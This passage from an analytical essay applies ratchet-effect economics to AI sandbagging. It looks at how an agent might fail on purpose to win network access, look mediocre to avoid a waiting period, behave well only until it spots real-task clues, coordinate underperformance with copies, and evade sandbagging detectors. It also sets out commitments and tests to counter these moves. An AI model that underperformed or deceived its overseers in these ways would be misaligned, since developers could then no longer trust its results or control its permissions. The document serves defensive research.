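The developer also has to keep to a permission schedule despite what it learns after testing. Bergemann and colleagues describe their framework as static and note that a designer may revise the terms based on the agent's past actions. In their model of sandbagging, the developer commits to the schedule, the system shows some level of ability, and the cap then stays fixed.

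If the developer can revise the common cap of 0.75, it can use what it learns from a batch of repairs. Afterward, it finds out how much each repair should have cost. A system with an ability of 1 will have overspent by 0.30 wherever the cap allowed, which reveals both its bias and its ability. The developer will then want to lower that system's cap to 0.70.

A system that foresaw this would overspend by only 0.22, like a system with an ability of 0.8, and get a cap of 0.78 next time. If the system's losses also grow with the square of the distance from its preferred outcome, it loses about 0.003 per repair in the first batch through this pretence. It then gains about 0.025 per repair in the second, nearly eight times as much, so the ratchet returns.

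A developer is more likely to keep to the schedule for systems whose bias falls with ability. Once it confirms that a system is able and has little bias, it wants to leave the cap at 0.90, so the system has no reason to fear a tighter one. This would change if later research convinced the developer that able systems were more dangerous than it had thought. Systems that had proved their ability would be the first to face tighter caps, and new systems that learned of this would have a reason to hide theirs.

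### Paying for an honest forecast

Instead of inferring ability from results, a principal can ask the agent how well it expects to do and attach a payment to the answer. Soviet planners tried this in the 1970s. They gave each factory a base target and invited it to propose its own, often a more ambitious one known as a counterplan. As Freixas and colleagues describe the scheme, the bonus depended on three rates. The factory earned β for each unit by which its forecast exceeded the base. It earned α for each unit it produced above its forecast, and lost γ for each unit by which it fell short:

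- **Output at or above the forecast:** bonus = B + β(forecast − base) + α(output − forecast)
- **Output below the forecast:** bonus = B + β(forecast − base) − γ(forecast − output)

B is a fixed sum. The scheme works because α < β < γ. For example, suppose a factory with a base of 100 can make 115 units, and α, β and γ are 20, 30 and 40 roubles (invented rates). Excluding B, its bonus for producing 115 units depends on its forecast as follows.

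| Forecast | Earned by the forecast | Adjustment for actual output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +300 | 300 |
| 110 | 300 | +100 | 400 |
| 115 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| 120 | 600 | −200 | 400 |
| 130 | 900 | −600 | 300 |

The honest forecast pays best. Each unit of understatement earns 20 roubles instead of 30, and each unit of overstatement earns 30 roubles but brings a penalty of 40.

A manager who is unsure how much the factory can make should choose a forecast with a (β − α)/(γ − α) chance of falling short. With these rates the chance is one half, so the forecast is the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Raising γ to 60 lowers the chance to one quarter. Planners could therefore raise γ to get safer forecasts where a shortage would do more damage.

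Freixas and colleagues note that an early forecast also gives planners time to find another supplier. The new Soviet bonus scheme made an honest forecast the single best choice, whereas under the older scheme it was only one of several that paid equally well.

### Why honest forecasts did not end the ratchet

All of this assumes that the base stays fixed. Suppose instead that next year's base is this year's base plus half of any output above it, and that the manager discounts the future at 10% a year, as in the earlier ratchet example. An honestly forecast extra unit still earns 30 roubles this year, but the higher bases in later years cost the factory 25 roubles in present value. That leaves the manager only 5 roubles for the effort.

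The manager's forecast can remain honest, because the new base depends on what the factory makes and not on what the manager predicted. The manager decides to make 105 units instead of 115, forecasts 105, and delivers 105. Planners who checked forecasts against results would find that they matched and might conclude that the scheme was working.

If the base follows the forecast instead, the manager has a reason to misreport as well. Forecasting one unit less costs 10 roubles this year and saves 25 roubles later. To make honest forecasting profitable again without changing β, planners would have to cut α from 20 roubles to less than 5. Factories would then earn very little for output above their forecast.

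The reform was supposed to fix the bases several years ahead, but planners rarely made that commitment. Freixas and colleagues analysed the new scheme without such a commitment and found that firms might still hide their ability. They left open whether firms gained less from hiding it under this scheme than under a simple bonus.

Fixing the base forever may not solve the problem either, because a fixed base eventually has little to do with what a factory can make. Freixas and colleagues report a result by the economist Bengt Holmström that revising targets is better than never changing them, despite the ratchet, as long as the planner announces the revision procedure in advance and keeps to it.

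### Ofgem's menu for network companies

Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, used a similar idea when setting price caps for electricity and gas network companies. Starting with its 2004 review of electricity distribution, it offered companies a menu of terms that depended on their spending forecasts. Companies that forecast low costs kept a larger share of any savings and received an extra payment, while those that forecast high costs got a larger allowance but kept less of what they saved.

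The following menu uses invented figures and follows the same principle. The regulator has estimated the company's costs at 100. The company's gain is the fixed payment plus its share of the difference between the allowance and its actual costs.

| Company's forecast | Allowance | Company's share of savings | Fixed payment | Gain if costs are 100 | Gain if costs are 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
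| 100 | 105 | 40% | 2.5 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| 120 | 110 | 30% | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| 140 | 115 | 20% | −2.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

Under the menu, a company does best by forecasting what it expects to spend, whether that is 100 or 120. It also keeps part of whatever it saves, so it still has a reason to cut costs after it has chosen.

The menu rewards honesty only if the regulator's own estimate does not depend on what the company says. If the regulator raised its estimate from 100 to 110 because of the companies' forecasts and past spending, and every sum of money on the menu rose by 10%, a company with costs of 100 would gain 8.95 instead of 4.5. That increase of 4.45 is more than four times the 1 it would have lost by overstating its costs by 20% under the original menu.

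Ofgem dropped the menu for the price controls that began in 2021. It found the menu complicated and doubted that it had made companies' forecasts more accurate. Companies had also continued to spend less than their allowances. Ofgem replaced the menu with rewards and penalties for the quality of business plans, and it let companies keep a larger share of savings where it was confident that it could estimate their costs independently. This suggests that a regulator using a menu still needs independent information about costs.

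### What could reward an AI system

To use such a scheme with an AI system, a developer has to decide what to ask the system and what to reward. It would be a serious mistake to ask the coding agent for the probability that it can finish an update with the network closed and reward accurate answers, because the agent controls the outcome. An agent with a 90% chance of success can guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting 0% and failing on purpose, whereas if it forecasts 90%, it will still sometimes fail.

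The Soviet rule avoids this by paying for ambition as well as accuracy. For a single job, the agent says whether it expects to succeed. With rates of 1, 2 and 3 (again invented), the payments are:

| Forecast | If the job succeeds | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 2 | −1 |
| Failure | 1 | 0 |

An agent with a 90% chance of success earns 1.7 on average if it forecasts success, and 0.9 if it forecasts failure but does its best. If it forecasts failure and then fails on purpose, it earns nothing. An agent with a 30% chance does better to forecast failure, which earns it 0.3 on average, than to forecast success, which loses it 0.1. The developer learns from the forecasts which jobs are likely to need an open network before any agent has failed at them.

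The payments have to outweigh whatever the agent gains from looser restrictions. If a forecast of failure often led the developer to open the network, the agent could accept losing the payment in exchange for access. In the earlier example, deliberate failure gained the agent 1.8 through the chance of an open network. Here, deliberate failure would lose it 1.7 in payments as well as the value of the finished update, so it would do better to be honest. But this comparison applies only if the agent values the payments.

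The easiest incentive for a developer to supply is reward during training. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents need not cost money and have no natural upper limit, so a developer could set the three rates as high as it liked. A planner, by contrast, had to pay in roubles. Such rewards can teach a system to forecast honestly and then do what it forecast, but a system already in use no longer receives them. A system that cared about something beyond the reward might also earn the reward throughout training and hide its ability later, when more was at stake.

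Developers could instead reward demonstrated ability with freedoms that carry little risk, such as more computing time, a longer run or first choice of jobs. They would keep restrictions that guard against serious harm the same for every system. An able system would then gain, and lose nothing, by showing its ability, as the permission schedule requires. But few freedoms are entirely harmless. More computing time helps a system finish an update, but it would also help the system search for a way around the network block.

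There is also little evidence that current systems want such rewards, and the agent Ramp Labs tested never requested a larger budget when it had the chance. Before building a scheme on a reward, a developer could offer it in return for some extra effort and see whether the agent makes that effort. An agent that ignores the offer would probably ignore the same reward in a forecasting scheme.

The strongest reward for a system that values its own continuation might be a promise that showing ability will not lead to its retirement or retraining. A developer can easily make this promise but will find it hard to keep if the system reveals an ability that frightens the developer. A system that anticipates this will trust the promise less from the start.

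## Committing in advance and setting terms by other systems' results

A developer can make deliberate failure pointless by deciding when to loosen a restriction without using the system's results. If the coding agent's network will open on 1 March whether or not it finishes the update, the agent faces the same terms afterwards either way, so qF equals qS in the failure test.

Opening network access on a date set in advance, rather than after failures, delays some work. Suppose 20 of 100 jobs need the network. With an honest agent, a developer who opens access after each failure gets all 100 done, while one who waits for the date gets 80 done and has to postpone the rest. But fixing the date makes the 20 failures more trustworthy evidence of which jobs need the network, because an agent that gains nothing by failing has no strategic reason to leave a job undone. If the developer used these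 failures to set restrictions on the next project, however, an agent that cared about that project would again have a reason to fail.

### Fixed dates, outside evidence and regular reviews

| When the restriction loosens | What the developer gives up | How failure could still pay |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Any response to what it learns before the date | The developer moves the date |
| When outside evidence shows that loosening is safe | A date to plan around, and any response to whether the work needs more freedom | The evidence includes the system's own results |
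| At reviews held at set intervals | Quick relief for jobs that need it | The review takes failures into account |

A fixed date is the simplest of these rules, but the network would open on 1 March even if the agent had spent February probing the sandbox for weaknesses. The developer can reserve the right to postpone the date after harmful behaviour. This slightly favours an idle agent, which is less likely to cause an accident that delays access, but it rewards underperformance much less than opening the network after every failure does.

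Outside safety evidence is evidence that the agent's performance can't affect, such as an independent team's finding that a new network filter blocks every attempt to upload files. If part of the case for opening the network is that the agent behaved well in tests, the agent still has no reason to fail at its work, but it has a reason to look harmless. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies similar reasoning to training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

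Reviews at set intervals completely remove the incentive to underperform only if the reviewers ignore the system's results. Otherwise they delay the reward. Suppose the developer reviews the network restriction every ten runs, and a failure in any of the ten counts equally. With the invented numbers from the failure test, an agent loses 1.2 by failing a run. It gains about 0.7 if it fails the first run, because the looser terms are so far off, and 1.8 if it fails the last. Failing is worthwhile only in the last four runs, which fits the way Chilean electricity distributors reported high costs around their price reviews. The developer could leave the last few runs out of each review, but a more patient agent would start failing earlier.

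### Why developers break such promises

After a failure, the developer and the user both want the work finished, and the log shows a blocked download. Nobody involved has an obvious reason to object to allowing network access.

A promise to keep the network closed is harder to enforce than most contracts, because the agent gains if the developer opens the network early and so has no reason to complain. Workers, by contrast, complain if an employer cuts a piece rate it had promised to keep. Economists call it renegotiation when both sides agree to abandon the terms they signed, and an agent that foresees this will act as if the original terms didn't exist. A promise not to tighten restrictions after success is different, because the agent loses when the developer breaks it.

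Giving in harms later jobs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that opening the network today rescues work worth 10 and creates a risk worth 2, but teaches later agents to fail at four jobs worth 3 each. The developer ends up 4 worse off, but the person who decides sees a gain of 8 today and may have moved to another project before the four jobs fail.

Gradual relaxation can go wrong even with an honest system. Turner reports in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that the AI researcher Abram Demski objected to the growing impact budget on these grounds, and Turner agreed that it was "asking to be abused by greedy (human) reasoning". The developer is supposed to stop at the first useful plan, but after getting one can easily imagine what a slightly larger budget would bring and can't see how close the dangerous plans are. In the example of the agent that speeds up a website, the developer should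 stop at a budget of 8. Three more doublings would do no harm, and each would make the next one seem safer, but the fourth would make seizing other companies' servers the agent's best plan.

Turner knew of no automatic way to find the lowest budget that is both safe and useful without building human values into the method. Turner still preferred gradual increases to a method with no adjustable budget, because nobody would know beforehand how much impact such a method would tolerate. That is a good reason to have an adjustable budget, but the person adjusting it could still raise it too far. A ceiling fixed before the first run would help, especially if only someone outside the project could raise it and that person was willing to refuse.

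### What AI companies have promised

In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a waiting period that doesn't depend on how well a model does its work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the wait an experiment (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

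A model can't shorten this wait by failing, but it might avoid it by seeming no better than its predecessors, since the rule covers only models that advance the frontier. It would gain little, because it would enter capabilities research only two weeks early. It would also have to look mediocre at everything, which would give the company less reason to use it for research.

Critics mainly complain that the wait is too short, and Häggström considers it hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the delay could grow over time. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legal minimum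 of 60 to 90 days. For the narrower problem of strategic underperformance, the length of the wait matters less than whether Anthropic sticks to it when a new model could help with something urgent.

Anthropic has tied other decisions to its safeguards. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment first, according to a passage from Amodei's essay in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A model can't end either delay by doing poor work. The commitment to delay training will be harder to keep if the safeguards are still not good enough in January.

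OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages: research in a sandbox, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. OpenAI reviews a model before moving it to the next stage, instead of setting a date for the move. Since the company tests alignment and monitors behaviour during internal use, a model would probably advance by seeming well behaved, and failing at useful work would not help it. But a company in a hurry could hold the review early, which it could not do with a fixed date.

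Companies have kept some promises and changed others. In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that it has since begun working with them. However, Anthropic also rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Whether or not the new version is better, the change shows that a company can revise its published rules on its own authority. Amodei hopes to formalise the newer steps over time and wants Congress to legislate on similar principles.

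Amodei also describes a pressure that could lead companies to keep such promises. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. By the same logic, a company that dropped the practice would lose recruits. This works for promises that outsiders can observe, but few job applicants will find out when a developer gave a coding agent network access.

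### Whether the system would believe the promise

A promise affects a system's behaviour only if the system expects the developer to keep it. Suppose the coding agent in the invented example thinks the developer will break the promise with probability x. Its expected gain from failing is then 1.8 times x. An agent that loses 1.2 by failing will finish the update as long as x is below two thirds. An agent with no interest in the update loses only 0.2, so it will fail if x is above about 11%. The developer therefore needs a more convincing promise for systems that care less about the work.

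Kimi's underperformance depended heavily on whether it believed the stated consequence of a high score, and training on invented documents strengthened that belief. A developer could use true documents to strengthen a model's belief in a stated consequence, such as records showing that network access stayed closed after earlier failures. But a model that has learned that developers can plant beliefs has reason to doubt those records too.

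The developer can build a record like this only by letting some jobs fail. When an agent succeeds with the network closed, nobody learns what the developer would have done after a failure. The developer therefore loses the work on the first few failed jobs before it has earned much trust.

Turner suggested a promise about shutdown that likewise works only if the agent believes it. People would commit to leaving the agent switched on until the end of its epoch unless they saw bad behaviour. The agent is penalised for changing its own chances of being shut down, so it would avoid anything that people might notice and dislike. If it thought people would switch it off at random, or never, it would expect its behaviour to have little effect on those chances, and the promise would do little to restrain it.

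### When a broken promise silences later agents

A principal that deals with many agents has more to lose by breaking its word. In *Turning the Ratchet*, Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025) modelled an employer with a large pool of workers, some of whom can produce at low cost. The employer can bind itself for only one period at a time. It promises extra pay to workers who reveal that their costs are low, but it could break that promise in the next period, once it knows how little they need. If it does, the other workers find out, and those who haven't yet revealed their costs never do.

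The employer keeps its promises as long as it still has enough to learn about its workers. Under the best arrangement, a few efficient workers reveal themselves in every period until eventually all of them have. Each gets extra pay for a limited time, after which the employer covers only that worker's cost of doing the work. The employer would prefer to pay the whole reward at once, to have fewer promises outstanding, but inefficient workers could then claim to be efficient, collect the money and quit.

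Ekmekci and colleagues proved that, when everyone is very patient and efficient workers aren't too common, the outcome depends on whether

gain from knowing a worker is efficient > profit given up per period of extra pay × discounted number of such periods

In the paper's example, q units of output are worth 2√q to the employer, and each unit costs an inefficient worker 3. The next table shows the calculation for both sides in the three cases the paper plots.

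| Efficient worker's cost per unit | Gain from knowing | Lowest cost of keeping promises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.19 | All efficient workers eventually reveal themselves |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.14 | All efficient workers eventually reveal themselves |
| 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.09 | None do |

When workers differ little, the employer can learn too little to make keeping its promises worthwhile. A developer might have the same problem if each new model improves only slightly on the last.

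The arrangement collapses with a fixed, finite group of patient workers. The employer has no reason to keep its promise to the last worker to reveal their ability, so that worker stays silent, and the same reasoning then applies to the one before. A steady supply of new workers prevents this, and faster turnover helps because the employer has less time to exploit each worker it has identified. AI models arrive in a similar way, since companies replace them every few months and want to know what each new one can do. But if a company expected one of its models to be the last whose honesty it needed, the arrangement would collapse as it does with a fixed group of workers.

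Later models also have to find out about the broken promise. Workers talk to one another, but a model learns how a developer treated its predecessors mainly from training data and logs, much of which the developer selects. Outside assessors could make a breach harder to hide. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which can publish their findings, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. These findings could end up in later models' training data.

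This theory best supports a promise not to exploit a system that has shown its ability. If a developer breaks a promise to keep the network closed after failures, later models have no grievance, but they learn that failing gets the network opened. This still harms the developer, because later models then fail more often and their results are less informative. A developer who understood this would have a reason to keep the promise.

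Developers also have an advantage over the employer in the model, whose workers can falsely claim to be efficient. A weak AI system can't pass a test that is beyond it, so the developer could grant the whole reward as soon as a system demonstrates an ability, leaving no promise to break later. This is safer with a reward such as extra computing time than with network access.

### Hiding which tasks are real

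Testing can also partly replace commitment if the system doesn't know when it is being tested. In the model of *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a system is either aligned or misaligned, and the developer decides after some tests whether to use it for a real task. The developer gains G if the system acts well in the real task and loses 1 if it acts badly. A misaligned system gains R by acting badly and loses 1 by acting well. Everyone gets zero if the developer doesn't use the system. The tests look exactly like the real task, and the system remembers nothing between runs.

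Suppose the developer uses only systems that act well in all N tests. A misaligned system has to act well with the same probability in every run, because it can't tell the runs apart. If it always acts badly, the developer never uses it, and if it always acts well, it does so in the real task too. Its best choice is to act well with probability

N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

If R is 1 (an illustrative value), the system has a 25% chance of passing when there is only one test. With ten tests, its chance of passing each one rises to 45%, but its chance of passing all ten is only about 0.04%.

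The developer can screen systems this way without a promise, because a system that has passed ten tests is very probably aligned and the developer wants to use it anyway. But the developer does need a binding promise to get good work out of misaligned systems. Suppose G and R are both 2. A misaligned system would be willing to act well up to two thirds of the time in return for a chance at the real task, and at that rate the developer would gain by using it. Without a binding promise, the developer would then use every system regardless of its test results, and a misaligned system that foresaw this would always act badly.

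The table shows the developer's average gain in this invented case if half of all systems are misaligned. Each figure is the most the developer can gain, or can approach with enough tests.

| What the system knows | With a binding promise | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| It can't tell tests from the real task | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| It remembers earlier runs but doesn't know how many tests there will be | 1.5 | 0.5 |

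The developer would also get 0.5 by using every system untested, so testing is useless in the last case. A system that remembers earlier runs can recognise the last possible run as the real task, and a misaligned one then acts badly. The developer learns nothing from its good behaviour before that, because an aligned system would have behaved the same way.

Current AI systems often detect when they are being tested. In the model, a developer who can commit in advance can still screen out misaligned systems when those systems see clues about which task is real, provided every clue that appears in real work also appears regularly in tests. If a clue appeared only in real work, such as a genuine customer's payment details, a misaligned system could behave well until it saw that clue.

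A developer who hid which runs counted towards the next decision on a restriction would still see the failures in the other runs and be tempted to open the network in response. Clearing the system's memory also weakens the protection that Ekmekci and colleagues describe, because agents that remember nothing can't notice a broken promise unless they learn of it some other way.

### Using other systems as a yardstick

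A fixed date makes the developer ignore evidence that a job needs more freedom. Other systems can supply that evidence. The developer might open the coding agent's network for a certain kind of update only if other models have failed at it with the network closed. The agent's own failure then does not affect the decision, but the developer can still relax a restriction under which no model can do the job.

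Economists call this yardstick competition. Andrei Shleifer proposed in 1985 that regulators set each utility's price by the costs of similar utilities. Suppose three utilities have costs of 90, 100 and 110. The cheapest may charge 105, the average cost of the other two. If it cuts its costs to 80, it still charges 105 and keeps the whole saving. The most expensive may charge only 95, so it loses money until it cuts its costs. Shleifer stressed that the regulator must be prepared to let such a firm go bankrupt, so the scheme also requires commitment. A developer likewise has to keep the network closed if its own agent fails the update that other models managed.

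A principal often looks at the agent's own results as well as other agents'. Margaret Meyer and John Vickers showed in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* (1997) that comparing agents can then either weaken the ratchet effect or make it worse, depending on what the agents have in common.

Suppose a worker's output depends on effort, ability and luck, that ability and luck vary equally, and that the employer bases the next target on its estimate of ability. If the employer observes only one worker, it attributes half of any unexpected increase in output to ability. If it observes ten workers who have the same luck, like farmers with the same weather, it can estimate that luck from the other nine. It then attributes about 91% of one worker's extra output to ability, which makes the ratchet stronger. If the ten have the same ability but separate luck, the employer can estimate that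 ability from the other nine, and one worker's extra output raises the estimate by only 9% of the increase.

For AI systems, the effect of comparison depends on what the developer is trying to find out. If the question is whether a restriction is too tight for a job that all the systems share, comparison reduces the incentive to fail, because each additional system gives any single failure less influence. But when the developer is testing whether a particular model has a dangerous ability, comparison gives that model more reason to lower its score, because other models' results show how hard the test is and so make its own score more informative. This doesn't apply to models so similar that one model's score reveals the others' ability.

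Competition can help in another way. The protection in Charness and colleagues' experiment held whether market conditions favoured firms or workers, as their theory predicted. The case that favours firms is more useful to a developer because it doesn't depend on better offers elsewhere. When workers compete for too few jobs, one who hides ability risks losing the work to one who doesn't. A developer could create similar pressure by giving several models the same job and assigning later jobs to whichever did best. If a model failed in order to get the network opened, a rival might then be the one to use it. But stronger pressure to win also gives models more reason to look for a way around the restriction.

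### If the systems share aims

Comparison stops working if the systems all underperform together. Suppose ten copies of the coding agent do similar jobs, and each copy's chance of getting an open network depends on the results of the other nine. In the example used for the failure test, an agent that failed raised its own chance by 50 percentage points. Under the new rule, it raises the chance of each of the other nine by about 5.6 points, which also adds up to 50.

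A copy that cares only about its own access gains nothing by failing. If a copy values the others' access as much as its own, failing still gains it 1.8 and loses it 1.2. It stops failing only if it values their access less than two thirds as much as its own. In the laboratory experiment by Cardella and Depew, the ratchet effect returned once workers could communicate, but copies that expect one another to reason alike might not need to communicate.

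Every model in a group that is holding back has to do so, because a single success with the network closed proves that the job was possible. The developer can make this harder by including models from other companies, or an older model too weak to plan a deception but good enough for the job. If each of five outside models has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of trying honestly and succeeding, the chance that at least one will expose the others is 41%. With ten models it is 65%. These figures assume that the models behave independently, which may not hold for models trained on much of the same text or on one another's output.

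## Deciding what to do after a failure

The coding agent reported that it could not finish the update, and the log shows a blocked download. Before changing the network settings, the developer should find out whether the update was possible without network access. Checking this takes less work than testing the agent for hidden ability, and often makes that testing unnecessary.

### Checking whether the restriction caused the failure

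The developer should restore the machine to the state it was in when the agent started, so that every new attempt faces the same files and the same closed network. A script can search the disk for older copies of the library. If the search is inconclusive, a programmer or a trusted older model can try the whole update with the agent's instructions, tools and time limit, though a programmer who has solved the same problem before has an advantage that the agent lacked.

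If anyone succeeds, the update was possible with the network closed. If everyone fails, the closed network was probably the obstacle, though they may all have missed a difficult solution. The developer should also rerun the agent, because an agent that normally finishes 80% of such jobs will fail one in five by chance. If a system can hide an ability but not fake one, as Bergemann and colleagues assume, a single success with the network closed shows that the agent can do the job.

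Another model's success is weaker evidence about the agent, because models have uneven strengths. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team of researchers prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform, and a second team tried to identify those two. A small model that the second team knew to be honest won or drew 97% of its games of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a surprisingly high score compared with larger models. A larger honest model could easily seem to be holding back by comparison.

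One of the five was a copy of that small model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. The rules also rewarded confident answers. A developer who expects too much of a new agent could similarly mistake weak ability for sandbagging.

### Fine-tuning on correct examples

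If the update was possible, the developer can train a copy of the agent on correct examples of similar work. A model that lacks a difficult skill is unlikely to learn it from one example, but one example may be enough to stop a capable model from holding back. Greenblatt and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on a few examples often restored abilities that researchers had locked behind a password. In the auditing contest, training on a single correct answer from a task restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that task.

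The same training sometimes improved honest models too, in one case by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. In noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the example. The developer should therefore test the coding agent with a different update that required a similar search, not with the solution to the failed one.

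The size of the improvement can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. One sandbagging model gained about 35 points on hacking exercises after training, but only 13 when the researchers supplied the password that unlocked its ability, so much of the larger gain may have been new skill.

The training examples have to match the circumstances of the failure. The model that sandbagged only on hacking exercises did not improve at them after training on other tasks. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained small models to fail mathematics problems whenever the prompt mentioned an audit. Fine-tuning one of these models on correct answers to prompts without that mention recovered none of the lost accuracy. In a small earlier test with another model, examples that included the mention raised accuracy from 4% to 24%.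 The coding agent's examples should likewise come from jobs with the network closed and the same instructions.

According to Redwood Research, a model that still performs worse than good examples after training on them probably lacked the ability to match them, but a model that does match them may be capable of more. This reasoning is weaker when people wrote the examples and an AI system would do the task differently.

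A model may also resist training meant to reveal its ability. Jang, Falck and colleagues showed this in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) with models they had built to resist. Fine-tuning on correct examples still restored those models' performance, within 10 training steps on biology questions and about 100 on programming.

If the trained copy can finish the update with the network closed, the developer can use it for the job without learning why the original failed. *Auditing Games* recommends this kind of training in the short term, because removing sandbagging proved easier than detecting it. The copy may still hold back on other kinds of work. The developer could also try the copy on a simulated network before opening the real one, to help judge what the original might do with more freedom. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes building a model to represent,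 on pessimistic assumptions, how a model that sandbagged in testing might behave in real use.

### Adding noise and comparing with earlier models

Another test adds small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These changes usually make an honest model perform worse, but a model that is deliberately underperforming may briefly improve, because the changes can disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before they destroy the underlying ability.

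Tice and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding noise to a sandbagging model's weights can raise its score, but the effect was much weaker in the auditing contest's models. On tasks where those models sandbagged, the best score with noise averaged about 9% above the ordinary score, compared with 4% on tasks where they performed well. The difference was too inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. Jang and colleagues had clearer results, since moderate noise improved their model's programming scores only when the model was holding back. The method requires access to the weights, which most users of commercial models don't have.

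A developer can also compare the agent with its predecessors. Suppose the last three models finished 60%, 68% and 75% of a standard set of 40 jobs with the network closed, which suggests about 80% for the new one. If the new model finishes only 55%, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because chance would usually move the result no more than about 13 points from 80%. But the developer may have designed the new model for other work, or the earlier models may have been holding back too, in which case the 80% estimate is too low.

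No study appears to have measured how well a comparison across generations detects sandbagging. The closest evidence comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which used the answers of up to 192 models to estimate how hard each test question was. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones then stands out, even if its total score looks normal. When set to flag 10% of ordinary models, this method caught at least 80% of cases in which a model changed its behaviour selectively. It may miss a model that changes its behaviour on every question, but comparing the model with its own earlier results can reveal the change.

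These results may not apply to models that hide their ability. The researchers told the models to be as cautious as possible on tests of harmful requests, so the models were exaggerating their caution rather than pretending to be incapable. A developer could still check the coding agent's record for the same pattern, such as the agent failing an easy update after finishing several harder ones.

### Changing the stakes and rewording the task

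If the agent failed in order to get network access, it should do better when failing cannot lead to access. The developer can test this by truthfully telling the agent, on similar jobs, that the network will stay closed whatever happens, and comparing the results with runs in which failure may open it.

The agent has to believe the statement. In one experiment in *Propensities Please*, the researchers gave DeepSeek V3.1 the goal of maximising its score on programming tests that honest code could not fully pass. When a notice said the monitor was out of order, the model cheated in 16% of runs. After training on documents that supported the notice, it cheated in 58%. It never cheated in runs where it expressed doubt about the notice in its reasoning.

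The researchers therefore treat a change in behaviour as evidence of a hidden tendency, but they don't rule one out if behaviour stays the same. Training on such documents also often damaged the models' reasoning, and the researchers had to add another training step to limit the damage. A developer who skipped that step might mistake the damage for sandbagging.

Rewording a task can help detect sandbagging without access to the model's weights. *Same Question, Different Lies* is based on the idea that a model without an ability gets confused in much the same way however the question is phrased. A model that is pretending has to choose how to look weak each time, and its choices may not match. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report that this check caught 67% of sandbagging cases and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones.

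Lin and colleagues also tested a detector trained to distinguish deceptive text from honest text. It caught 89% of cases when the honest and sandbagged answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. A developer should therefore measure false alarms on honest work by the same agent.

Asking the agent whether it held back is a poor test. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on 6 of 11.

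### How reliable these tests are

The investigators in the auditing contest had several of these tests and still lost. After 160 hours of work without training the models, they had classified one of the five correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. After another 80 hours, this time with training, they had classified two of the five correctly. They ran out of time to train the second sandbagger on the hacking exercises, which would probably have revealed that it was sandbagging. The researchers caution that ten models, including those from a trial round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

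A detector can also stop working once a model adapts to it. Soopal and colleagues tested a detector that looked only at a model's written answers. It initially ranked a sandbagged answer as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 98% of the time. After the researchers twice retrained the model to avoid detection, this fell to 56%, barely better than guessing. Another detector, which read the model's internal activity, flagged 99% of examples from honest models that had only received some extra training.

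A test can also miss sandbagging by changing the conditions that cause it. Soopal and colleagues built eight other models that lost between 40 and 84.5 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned an audit. Mentioning an audit lowered accuracy by at most 10 points under the slightly different instructions that the detectors used. The developer should check that the original failure still occurs under the test's instructions before concluding that the coding agent is honest.

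### What a flag or a clean result means

A developer needs to combine the test result with how likely deliberate failure was beforehand. Suppose that 5% of failures are deliberate, and that a test catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 5% of honest failures. The 5% starting figure is invented, while the test's accuracy is close to that of the rewording check. Out of 10,000 failures, the results would be:

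| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate failures | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Honest failures | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |

A flag raises the probability that a failure was deliberate from 5% to about 42% (350 of 825 flagged failures). A clean result lowers it to about 1.6% (150 of 9,175). Most flagged failures are still honest, so a developer who replaced every flagged model would replace more honest models than dishonest ones.

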